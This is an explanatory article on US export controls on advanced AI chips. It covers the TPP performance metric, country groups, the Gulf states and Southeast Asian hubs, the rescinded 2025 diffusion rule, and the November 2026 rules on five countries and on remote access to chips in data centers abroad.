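# US controls on AI chips for Gulf states and smuggling hubs, and what a tiered country licensing system would need

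## How do US export controls on AI chips sort countries?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. The main target is China, because American officials fear that access to the chips would speed up its military modernization and strengthen its surveillance systems.

Most countries are not targets of the controls, but some still matter to the policy. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the other Gulf states are American partners with the money and energy to build very large data centers. Malaysia and Singapore are trading hubs from which chips can be sent on to China. The US government has never settled how to treat such countries. It imposed a license requirement on chip exports to the Gulf states in 2023, published a worldwide plan in January 2025 and dropped that plan four months later. In 2026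 it eased the rules for the UAE and tightened them for five other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

### The agency and the reach of its rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) and some military items. The BIS mission statement, printed in press releases such as *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the agency to both effective export controls and American leadership in technology. Those aims conflict whenever a foreign customer wants chips that might later end up in China.

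Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act also exempts the agency from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and wait for comments, so BIS can change a country's standing immediately. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the rule that eased controls on the UAE, took effect on July 10, 2026, the day the public could first read it.

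The agency's basic tool is the license requirement, under which a company must get permission from BIS before making a particular shipment. How much this restricts trade depends on how BIS judges the applications. The regulations also contain license exceptions, which let a company ship without applying if it meets their conditions.

US export controls still apply to chips after they are first sold abroad. If a company ships servers from California to a data center in Riyadh, the shipment is an export. If the Saudi owner then sells the servers to another firm in Riyadh, the sale is an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. If the new owner sends them to Shenzhen, the shipment is a reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS can require a license at each of these steps, and a Saudi company that proceeds without a required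 license breaks American law.

Many AI chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia, the market leader, designs its chips in the United States and has the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asserts authority over such chips through the foreign direct product rule. Under the version in the bureau's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a foreign-made item is subject to the regulations if it meets a product condition and a destination condition. The product condition covers powerful chips that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every factory able to make advanced chips relies on American tools somewhere, so nearly all powerful chips meet this condition.

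The destination condition covered only China in October 2022. BIS extended it to Macau in January 2023, to a longer list of countries that October, and to the whole world in January 2025. BIS kept the worldwide scope in November 2026 while removing most of the other January 2025 changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

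Until that month, the rules covered the movement of chips but not their use over a network. BIS had concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside the regulations, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

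### How the rules measure a chip

The controls apply to chips above a certain computing power, which BIS expresses as total processing performance (TPP). The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the step that neural networks repeat most. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The score is therefore the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits. If a chip contains several processing units, the chip's score is the sum of theirs.

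The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips generally work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives a chip roughly the same score at either length. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits has the same score. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

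Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022 and became a common benchmark for AI computing, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, for calculations that skip some of the zeros, but BIS ignores it. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 36,000, a little more than twice the H100's.

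The main threshold is 4,800 TPP. The H100 has more than three times that, and the B200 has seven and a half times. BIS now uses the same unit for whole data centers. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That equals roughly 760 H100s or 333 B200s.

If the threshold covered only total processing performance (TPP), buyers could avoid it by ordering many small chips and wiring them together. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimeters. A data center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its performance density is 5.92 or more. BIS also created a license exception for a band of less powerful data center chips, but exporters to China must first notify the agency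 and give it 25 days to object.

The 2022 controls covered powerful chips only if they could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia got around this by making the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections for the Chinese market. BIS removed the connection speed requirement in 2023, after finding that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as controlled ones.

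### Country groups

BIS sorts countries into groups, and a country can be in several. Group A:5 holds close partners such as Japan, Germany and India, which qualify for the most generous license exceptions. Group A:6 is a shorter list of partners, including Israel and Singapore, that have narrower privileges. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, and group D:4 holds countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

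The 2022 controls applied only to China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong, and made little use of the country groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Macau in January 2023. In October 2023 it switched to a rule based on the groups. A chip above the threshold needed a license if it was going to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country was also in A:5 or A:6. BIS said it wanted to stop chips from being diverted to China through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

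That formula covered the Gulf states because they are in group D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already listed Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE there, twelve years before the chip rule. Bahrain and Kuwait belong to the same group. The Gulf states have been under a license requirement since the rule took effect on November 17, 2023, although much of the debate since then has been about whether to "extend" chip controls to them.

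Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil remain entirely outside group D in the Bureau of Industry and Security's current *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Brazil is a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate limits on missile exports.

The groups were a poor fit for the purpose. BIS had created D:4 because of concerns about rockets and drones. For the UAE, membership meant extra restrictions on goods for missile systems with a range of 300 kilometers or more, which has little to do with the risk that a company in Dubai will forward servers to Shenzhen. A list based on the risk of chip diversion would be unlikely to include Oman and leave out Singapore. But exporters already knew how to use the groups, and BIS could act without accusing any particular partner of tolerating smugglers.

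### How BIS judges an application

BIS can treat two countries very differently even when both face the same license requirement, because it sets a standard of review for each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS expects to grant the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it expects to refuse, and the applicant has to show why the sale deserves an exception. Under case-by-case review, it begins with no expectation either way.

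In 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for exports to China, Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5. It set a presumption of approval for the other countries under the new requirement, including the Gulf states. On paper, the rule let the US government review and block any large sale to Saudi Arabia or the UAE, though it expected most sales to go ahead. BIS estimated that the 2023 changes would add only about 200 license applications a year.

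| Destination | Relevant groups in 2023 | License needed for an H100? | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | Yes | Denial |
| Macau | D:1, D:4 | Yes | Denial |
| Saudi Arabia, UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | D:4 | Yes | Approval |
| Vietnam | D:1 | Yes | Approval |
| Israel | D:4, A:6 | No | – |
| Singapore | A:6 | No | – |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | None of these | No | – |
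| Japan, Germany | A:5 | No | – |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change the standard it uses to review license applications without changing which exports need a license. It did this for China in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Chinese buyers still needed a license, but approval became more likely. A proposal to "require licenses" for a country is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the review standard.

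### The headquarters test

Every "No" in the table has an exception that depends on who the buyer is. By 2023 BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers outside China. Controls based only on destination would not have covered a Chinese cloud company's data center in Malaysia, or even in Germany.

BIS therefore added the headquarters test, which requires a license for sales anywhere in the world, including in A:5 countries, if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The test also overrides the more lenient review standard for places like the Gulf. BIS presumes it will approve an application to supply a Saudi company in Riyadh, but presumes it will deny one to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary next door.

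The test is demanding for exporters, who have to find out who ultimately owns a customer. In 2023, in countries outside the group-based requirement, it applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a company covered by the test. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case. The Bureau of Industry and Security was unsure how well this would work and asked the public whether companies could get the information they needed. A Singapore company owned by Chinese individuals, with no Chinese parent company, would seem to fall outside the test, however close its ties to China.

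For about a year, exporters could not be certain that the test was still in force. CM Trade Law (2026), a blog of the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the confusion to the diffusion rule of January 2025, in which BIS folded the test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the new requirements, it did not make clear whether the older test still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the test had applied all along, wherever the buyer operated.

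### The steps so far

- **October 2022:** BIS required licenses for advanced AI chips going to China. It added Macau three months later.
- **October 2023:** BIS extended the requirement to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not in A:5 or A:6, which brought in the Gulf states, and introduced the headquarters test.
- **January 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security published the diffusion rule, a worldwide license requirement with three tiers of countries.
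- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In practice it went back to the country groups and the headquarters test.
- **July 2026:** BIS moved the UAE from D:4 to A:5 and let the UAE's government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a license.
- **November 2026:** In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency formally rescinded the diffusion rule, added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and brought data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies under control.

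## What did the diffusion rule do, and why was it dropped?

The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule in its last week in office. Until then, BIS had required licenses for destinations it considered a concern, and most countries needed none. The new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required a license to export any chip above the main threshold to any country, unless one of several exceptions applied. It took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

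### The three tiers

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in one of these countries could buy chips there without a license if it first signed a certification that, unless BIS agreed, it would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the tier or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. For buyers receiving 253 million TPP in total, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certification to BIS.

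The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5. The law firm Perkins Coie listed 22 of these, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for all of them.

Every other country fell into the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* put the number at about 120, though subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 members of the United Nations leaves roughly 150. These countries had little in common and included the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, India, Israel, Brazil, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal. The Gulf states already needed licenses, so the new restriction for them was a limit on quantity. Companies in Poland or Singapore had been able to buy chips without a license, but now they needed one and faced a limit as well.

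### What the middle tier could buy

A buyer in the middle tier could obtain chips in several ways, each with its own limit. The conversions below use the H100's score of about 15,800 TPP.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary license | 790 million per country, 2025–2027 combined | About 50,000 |
| Ordinary license, if the country's government signed an agreement | Up to 1.58 billion per country, 2025–2027 combined | About 100,000 |
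| Small order, no license | 26.9 million per buyer per year | About 1,700 |
| Vetted company based anywhere outside the bottom tier | 633 million per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Vetted company based in the top tier | 7% of the company's computing power in any one country, 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

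The country cap governed ordinary licenses. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached the cap, and would then refuse further applications. Applicants had to attach a purchase order for an actual sale, which would have made it harder to reserve part of a cap with speculative requests. BIS planned to publish the total of these orders so that a company in Poland, for example, could see how much of the country's cap remained. Chips that broke down or left the country would no longer count toward the cap.

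Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, did not count toward the country cap. BIS considered that amount well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), the seller had to ship directly to the final owner, and distributors could not use the exception. The seller also had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer was still within its annual limit, and to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. But the rule did not limit the number of buyers, so thirty companies buying the maximum could have brought in as many chips in one year as the country cap allowed in three. A smuggling network with enough shell companies might have tried the same thing, and BIS would have depended on the statements and notices to catch it.

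Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, which are companies that BIS vets once and then allows to receive chips without a license for each shipment. BIS had opened this program to data centers in October 2024. The diffusion rule split the program into two authorizations, both of which required companies to meet security standards.

The "universal" authorization was for companies based in the top tier, such as the large American cloud providers. One approval covered data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier. In exchange, the company had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could install up to 250,000 in the middle tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one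 country there, such as the UAE. To install all 250,000, it would have had to build in at least four middle-tier countries. Companies also had to tell BIS 180 days before shipping chips to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips between countries.

The "national" authorization was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier. Each company's allowance per country started at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and was to rise to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. BIS estimated how large a cluster, or group of linked chips, a developer would need to train the most advanced models, and set the allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind that estimate.

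BIS could also raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

Purchases by companies with the national authorization did not count toward the country cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country. Three of them in Saudi Arabia could have held 960,000 H100s in 2027, about nineteen times the cap of 50,000. The cap mainly restricted large purchases by companies that BIS had not vetted, and it would have become tighter over time. BIS estimated that 50,000 H100s was more than a cluster one generation behind the frontier in early 2025, but less than a sixth of one in 2027. A middle-tier country with serious AI ambitions would therefore have needed vetted companies, whether local or American. BIS intended this, and wrote that the caps would encourage companies to qualify.

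### Controls on the models themselves

The rule also required licenses for model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training, which largely determine what it can do. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and copy it without limit. BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for exports of the most advanced weights to places outside the top tier. Companies based in the top tier could still store weights in their own middle-tier data centers if they met security conditions.

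The control covered only models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations whose developers had not published the weights. It also excluded any model less capable than the best one with published weights, since an adversary would have no reason to steal it. As published models improved, the control would have covered only the newer and stronger unpublished ones. BIS placed no new restrictions on using models through an app or a programming interface, so a business in Jakarta could have kept using the best American models over the internet.

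### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

BIS based its 2022 and 2023 controls on the judgment that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the Chinese military. It wrote the diffusion rule to address the risks of selling very large numbers of chips to other countries.

One reason for the rule was that BIS wanted the largest clusters in places where theft and diversion were least likely. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the aim as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the finished weights can be stolen wherever a company keeps them. BIS argued that some risk remained even with a trustworthy company in an allied country, and that the risk was greatest for the most advanced models. BIS also expected the delay for other countries to leave time to study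 each generation of models and develop safeguards before the capability spread.

BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where the chips weren't controlled. The headquarters test could stop such sales only if the seller found out who owned the buyer. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS see where large shipments were going and who would use them, and attach conditions before the chips left.

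These arguments apply to different countries. The concern about smuggling applies to trading hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore. The concern about where frontier computing is located applies to any country outside the closest allies, especially those able to build giant data centers, such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Portugal is neither a known smuggling hub nor a likely home for the world's largest clusters, yet it got the same cap as all four. BIS used a single tier for several problems, which made the rule harder to defend country by country.

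### Objections to the details

The rule was dropped amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Many of the complaints were about where BIS had drawn the lines and how it had set the numbers, and a different tiered rule could have addressed them.

Allied governments objected to the tiers they were placed in. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier, and the European Commission responded that it was in America's economic and security interest to sell chips to the whole EU without limits. BIS had given its two criteria for the top tier but did not explain why Spain met them and Portugal did not. The critics had the better argument on this point, though BIS could have resolved the objection by moving a few countries.

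The uniform cap was also hard to justify. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* predicted that giving every country the same allocation, "be it India or the Solomon Islands", would create a "compliance nightmare". BIS answered that the cap was only a default and that companies needing more could seek validated status. That would have helped large Indian firms with the staff to complete an intensive application, but it would have done less for the many mid-sized ones, which would have had to compete for the same 50,000 H100s in a country of more than 1.4 billion people.

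Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security. Its government affairs head, Ned Finkle, complained in January 2025 that the rule would control technology already common in gaming computers. BIS had largely dealt with that problem by widening an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centers could go to any country outside the bottom tier without a license. Nvidia's complaint about lost data center sales was more substantial, since limiting those sales was one of the rule's purposes.

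Under the percentage limits, how much an American cloud company could build in one country depended on how much it built elsewhere. BIS anticipated this concern in the rule, writing that American developers might need large clusters abroad and that the universal authorization would let them build in many countries with one approval. This was an advantage over applying for a license for each project, but a company that had already concentrated its foreign data centers in one middle-tier country could have quickly reached the 7% limit.

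The Trump administration objected mainly to the rule's burden. BIS, under its new leadership, called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" in a statement that Jenner & Block quoted. The previous leadership had argued that the exceptions would let most trade continue largely unimpeded. Both descriptions are fair. A university buying a few hundred chips would have had little to do, but BIS would have had to keep a running account for well over a hundred countries, check annual limits for individual buyers and vet data center companies worldwide. That would have been a very different job from handling the roughly 200 extra applications a year that BIS had expected in 2023.

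### Objections to any tiers at all

Other critics would have opposed even a well-designed tiered system. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration said that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Defenders could reply that the rule offered countries a way to improve their terms, and that US export controls had ranked countries for decades through the country groups. The administration later gave the UAE better treatment than its neighbors and singled out five countries for new license requirements. This suggests that it objected more to ranking nearly every country publicly and at once than to ranking countries at all.

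Fatih Oktay argued in The Diplomat's *Framework for AI Diffusion* that the rule would divide the world into AI "haves" and "have nots" according to their willingness to side with the United States against China. BIS's best answer was that people everywhere could still use the most advanced models over the internet and buy chips for less demanding work. That addresses concerns about access to AI services, but it does not satisfy a government that wants to own the computers its economy depends on, or that fears Washington might one day cut off the service.

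The most strategically important objection was that limits would drive customers to China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued in February 2025 that middle-tier partners such as Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel and the UAE would look elsewhere if they could not count on American chips. They could have switched to China only if it had good chips to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had ordered it not to enforce the rule, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. By his estimate, China could not have replaced American suppliers on a large scale in 2025. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese production grows, and a rule with caps running through 2027 had to allow for that.

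### Eighteen months on the books

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, that it would formally rescind the rule by regulation and issue a replacement later. Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of American chips to train Chinese models, and how companies could protect their supply chains from diversion. Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export risks, saw a narrower focus on China in these documents.

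The formal rescission took 18 months. BIS could announce in a press release that it would stop enforcing the rule, but removing it from the Code of Federal Regulations required a new rule. Commerce worked on a replacement and withdrew one draft in March 2026. In the meantime, the regulations required a license for a large shipment to Singapore, but BIS had told its officials to ignore that requirement.

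In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether BIS had violated the Congressional Review Act by not sending the press release to Congress. The act requires an agency to send Congress each new rule before it takes effect, so that Congress can reject it. Commerce argued that BIS did not need to send the press release, because the announcement was only the start of a process and told the public how the agency would use its discretion.

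GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026) accepted half of that argument. GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, because BIS had taken none of the steps needed to complete it. But the order not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone. By suspending requirements for a whole industry, BIS had in effect made a new rule, which it should have submitted to Congress. GAO also stated that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect.

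The decision did not lead BIS to start enforcing the rule, but it left exporters at legal risk. A company that shipped chips without a license in 2025 might have broken the regulations as written, even though it followed the announced policy. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Companies could argue that they had relied on BIS's announcement, but Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their sales against the unenforced rule.

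The November 2026 rule ended this uncertainty for new exports. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule and confirmed that it had never enforced it. BIS removed the caps and the controls on model weights from the regulations but kept two parts of the old rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

One is the exception for chip manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the bottom tier receive controlled chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store them, but not to train AI models. BIS wrote it to protect supply chains from the worldwide license requirement. It is still useful now that Malaysia and Singapore, where many companies package and test chips, have a license requirement of their own.

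The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS require licenses for another country without first extending its authority to foreign-made chips going there.

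## What did the November 2026 rule put in its place?

The November 2026 rule replaced the three tiers with two narrower controls. The first requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The second requires a license to supply any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. The second also covers companies from Macau and the other D:5 countries, such as Russia and Iran, but China is the main concern.

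With the diffusion rule gone, the older license requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 is formally back, as Morrison Foerster notes. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman therefore face the same requirement as in 2023. The UAE does not, because BIS moved it out of D:4 in July.

BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects public comments. BIS uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.

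### Licenses for five countries

BIS named the five countries in the chip controls themselves rather than moving them into one of the D groups, which would have added restrictions on unrelated goods such as missile parts. The requirement covers shipments to the five countries and transfers within them. If a company in Penang sells its old H100 servers to a company in Johor, it now needs permission from BIS, even if it bought the servers when Malaysia had no license requirement.

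According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs no license if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud provider can therefore keep adding chips to its data centers in Malaysia while BIS tracks where they go.

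The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over all others in these markets. Even a Singaporean company building in Singapore needs a license, as does a Japanese or German company building there. The diffusion rule had given companies from 18 partner countries privileges similar to those of American ones. BIS has a practical reason to prefer American firms, because it can inspect and punish them more easily than foreign ones. But a Japanese company with a good compliance record may not pose a higher risk of diversion than an American start-up.

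For the five countries, the new requirement is looser than the diffusion rule because it sets no national cap, so BIS could in principle license far more than 50,000 H100s for Malaysia. It is also stricter, because BIS removed the exception for small orders along with the caps. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian university could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, but now it appears to need one even for a single server.

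If BIS presumes approval for the five countries, as it did for the Gulf states in 2023, most sales will go ahead after some delay, and the rule will mainly provide better information about who is buying. If BIS is reluctant to approve large orders, the requirement could limit a country's supply as effectively as a cap, but buyers would have no published number to plan around.

The Secretary of Commerce can also add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Commerce could therefore add a partner without consulting the State Department, which would have to deal with the diplomatic consequences.

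BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists several possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower standing in the US export control system;
- temporary export bans on the foreign companies or people involved, or their addition to the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a license for goods they could otherwise receive freely.

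Some of these measures would hurt far more than the chip requirement. A lower standing could affect trade in many kinds of dual-use goods, and import restrictions could reach industries unrelated to computing. The threat of these measures gives governments a reason to police their own companies, which a license requirement alone does not.

### Why these five?

BIS describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made that determination. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objected that BIS had not published the evidence for each country or shown how much of the problem new licenses would solve and how much depended on better enforcement of the existing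 rules.

The reasons for listing Singapore and Malaysia are the easiest to guess. Both are trading hubs with large data center industries. BIS also issued the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned amid scrutiny of ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Bureaucracy Times noted that Thailand, like Malaysia, has complex electronics and logistics networks, and that Indonesia's digital economy is growing. None of this proves that a government tolerates smuggling, and many countries outside the list have similar industries.

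Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain because it is far from the other four countries. It suggests that BIS had information about particular companies or shipments, or expected smugglers to move there once Southeast Asia became harder to use. Either could justify a license requirement. BIS may have good reasons to keep intelligence secret, but it could still publish its criteria. Without them, Brazil's government cannot easily tell what it would have to change to get off the list, and outsiders cannot tell whether BIS would judge another country by the same standard.

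The choice also reversed the positions of Singapore and the UAE. In June 2026, Singaporean companies could buy H100s without a license, while companies in the UAE needed one. By the end of November, Singaporean companies needed a license and approved companies in the UAE did not.

### How renting chips became a matter for export controls

The country requirement uses a familiar tool, but to control remote access, BIS had to deal with its earlier position on cloud computing. Export controls apply to goods, software and technology. A customer who rents computing power sends in data and gets back results, while the chips stay where they are. BIS had left this kind of service outside its regulations in its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

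It took a similar view of software, as Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A company could let foreign customers use commercial or dual-use software on an American server without this counting as an export, as long as the customers could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

These opinions date from before the chip controls, when the main concern was whether a cloud provider needed a license to serve an ordinary foreign customer. The opinions had a much larger effect once the controls began, because a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that could not buy chips under the headquarters test could rent them from a Malaysian company and train the same models.

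The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension" of the headquarters test. New section 744.24 of the regulations controls chips according to their intended use. A company needs a license to ship chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS still does not treat renting as an export, so the rule controls the shipment, over which BIS already had authority.

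The same approach covers chips already abroad. Because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer, a data center that starts renting large numbers of chips to a Chinese company needs a license, even though the chips never leave the building. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position considerably but does not overturn it. A data center can still rent a smaller number of chips to a Chinese company without a license. The new control also appears not to cover data centers in the United States, because BIS describes it as covering shipments to overseas data centers, and delivering chips from a warehouse in California to a data center in Virginia is not an export. If so, a Chinese company could still rent from an American data center on terms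 that would require a license in Malaysia, though US investigators could at least reach the American data center easily.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote access to an item as well as its export. The bill would give BIS clearer authority when no chips move and nobody changes how they are used.

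### What triggers the requirement

A seller needs a license if, at the time of the transaction, it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides covered access. As with the headquarters test, knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable. Suppose Nvidia sells servers to a Malaysian data center in January and has no reason to expect Chinese customers. If the data center signs a large Chinese customer in June, Nvidia has not broken the rule, but the data center needs a license before it starts serving that customer.

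BIS requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether people or companies from Macau or D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control them, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. This investigation is broader than the license requirement, which depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For example, the investigation should reveal that Chinese individuals own a Singapore company, but that company may not count as a covered customer.

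The control applies once access exceeds a threshold of 12 million TPP. A standard H100 server contains eight chips and scores 8 × 15,832, or about 127,000 TPP, so it takes 95 servers to exceed the threshold. Nvidia sells its newer Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Each rack scores about 2.6 million TPP if its chips match the B200, so it takes five racks to exceed the threshold.

This threshold is low by industry standards. Ninety-five H100 servers use about one megawatt of electricity, and companies now plan AI data centers of several hundred megawatts. The diffusion rule's exception for small orders allowed each buyer more than twice the threshold every year. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the diffusion rule's controls on model weights began.

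BIS had reasons to set the threshold below what frontier training requires. The rule is also meant to limit the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them. BIS cites cyberattacks and weapons development among the possible uses of these models. Developers also need computing power for experiments and for training smaller models. But many ordinary commercial customers will exceed the threshold too, and more will as chips improve, because it will take fewer chips to reach 12 million TPP.

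TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, not the total over a year. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s continuously for three years would stay below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a week would exceed it.

**Linked data centers.** The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the customer's chips between two connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies often run their data centers this way, so several sites in different countries could count as one. Morrison Foerster advises these companies to consider separating the computing power they provide to covered customers from the rest.

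Unconnected data centers seem to count separately, which leaves a way around the control. A Chinese developer could rent 750 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators and have 15,000 in total. It would struggle to use them for one large training run, because the chips would need to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them "linked". But it could run separate experiments at each site, or use all the chips to serve its customers. To stop this, BIS would have to count chips by customer and collect information from operators who do not know about one another.

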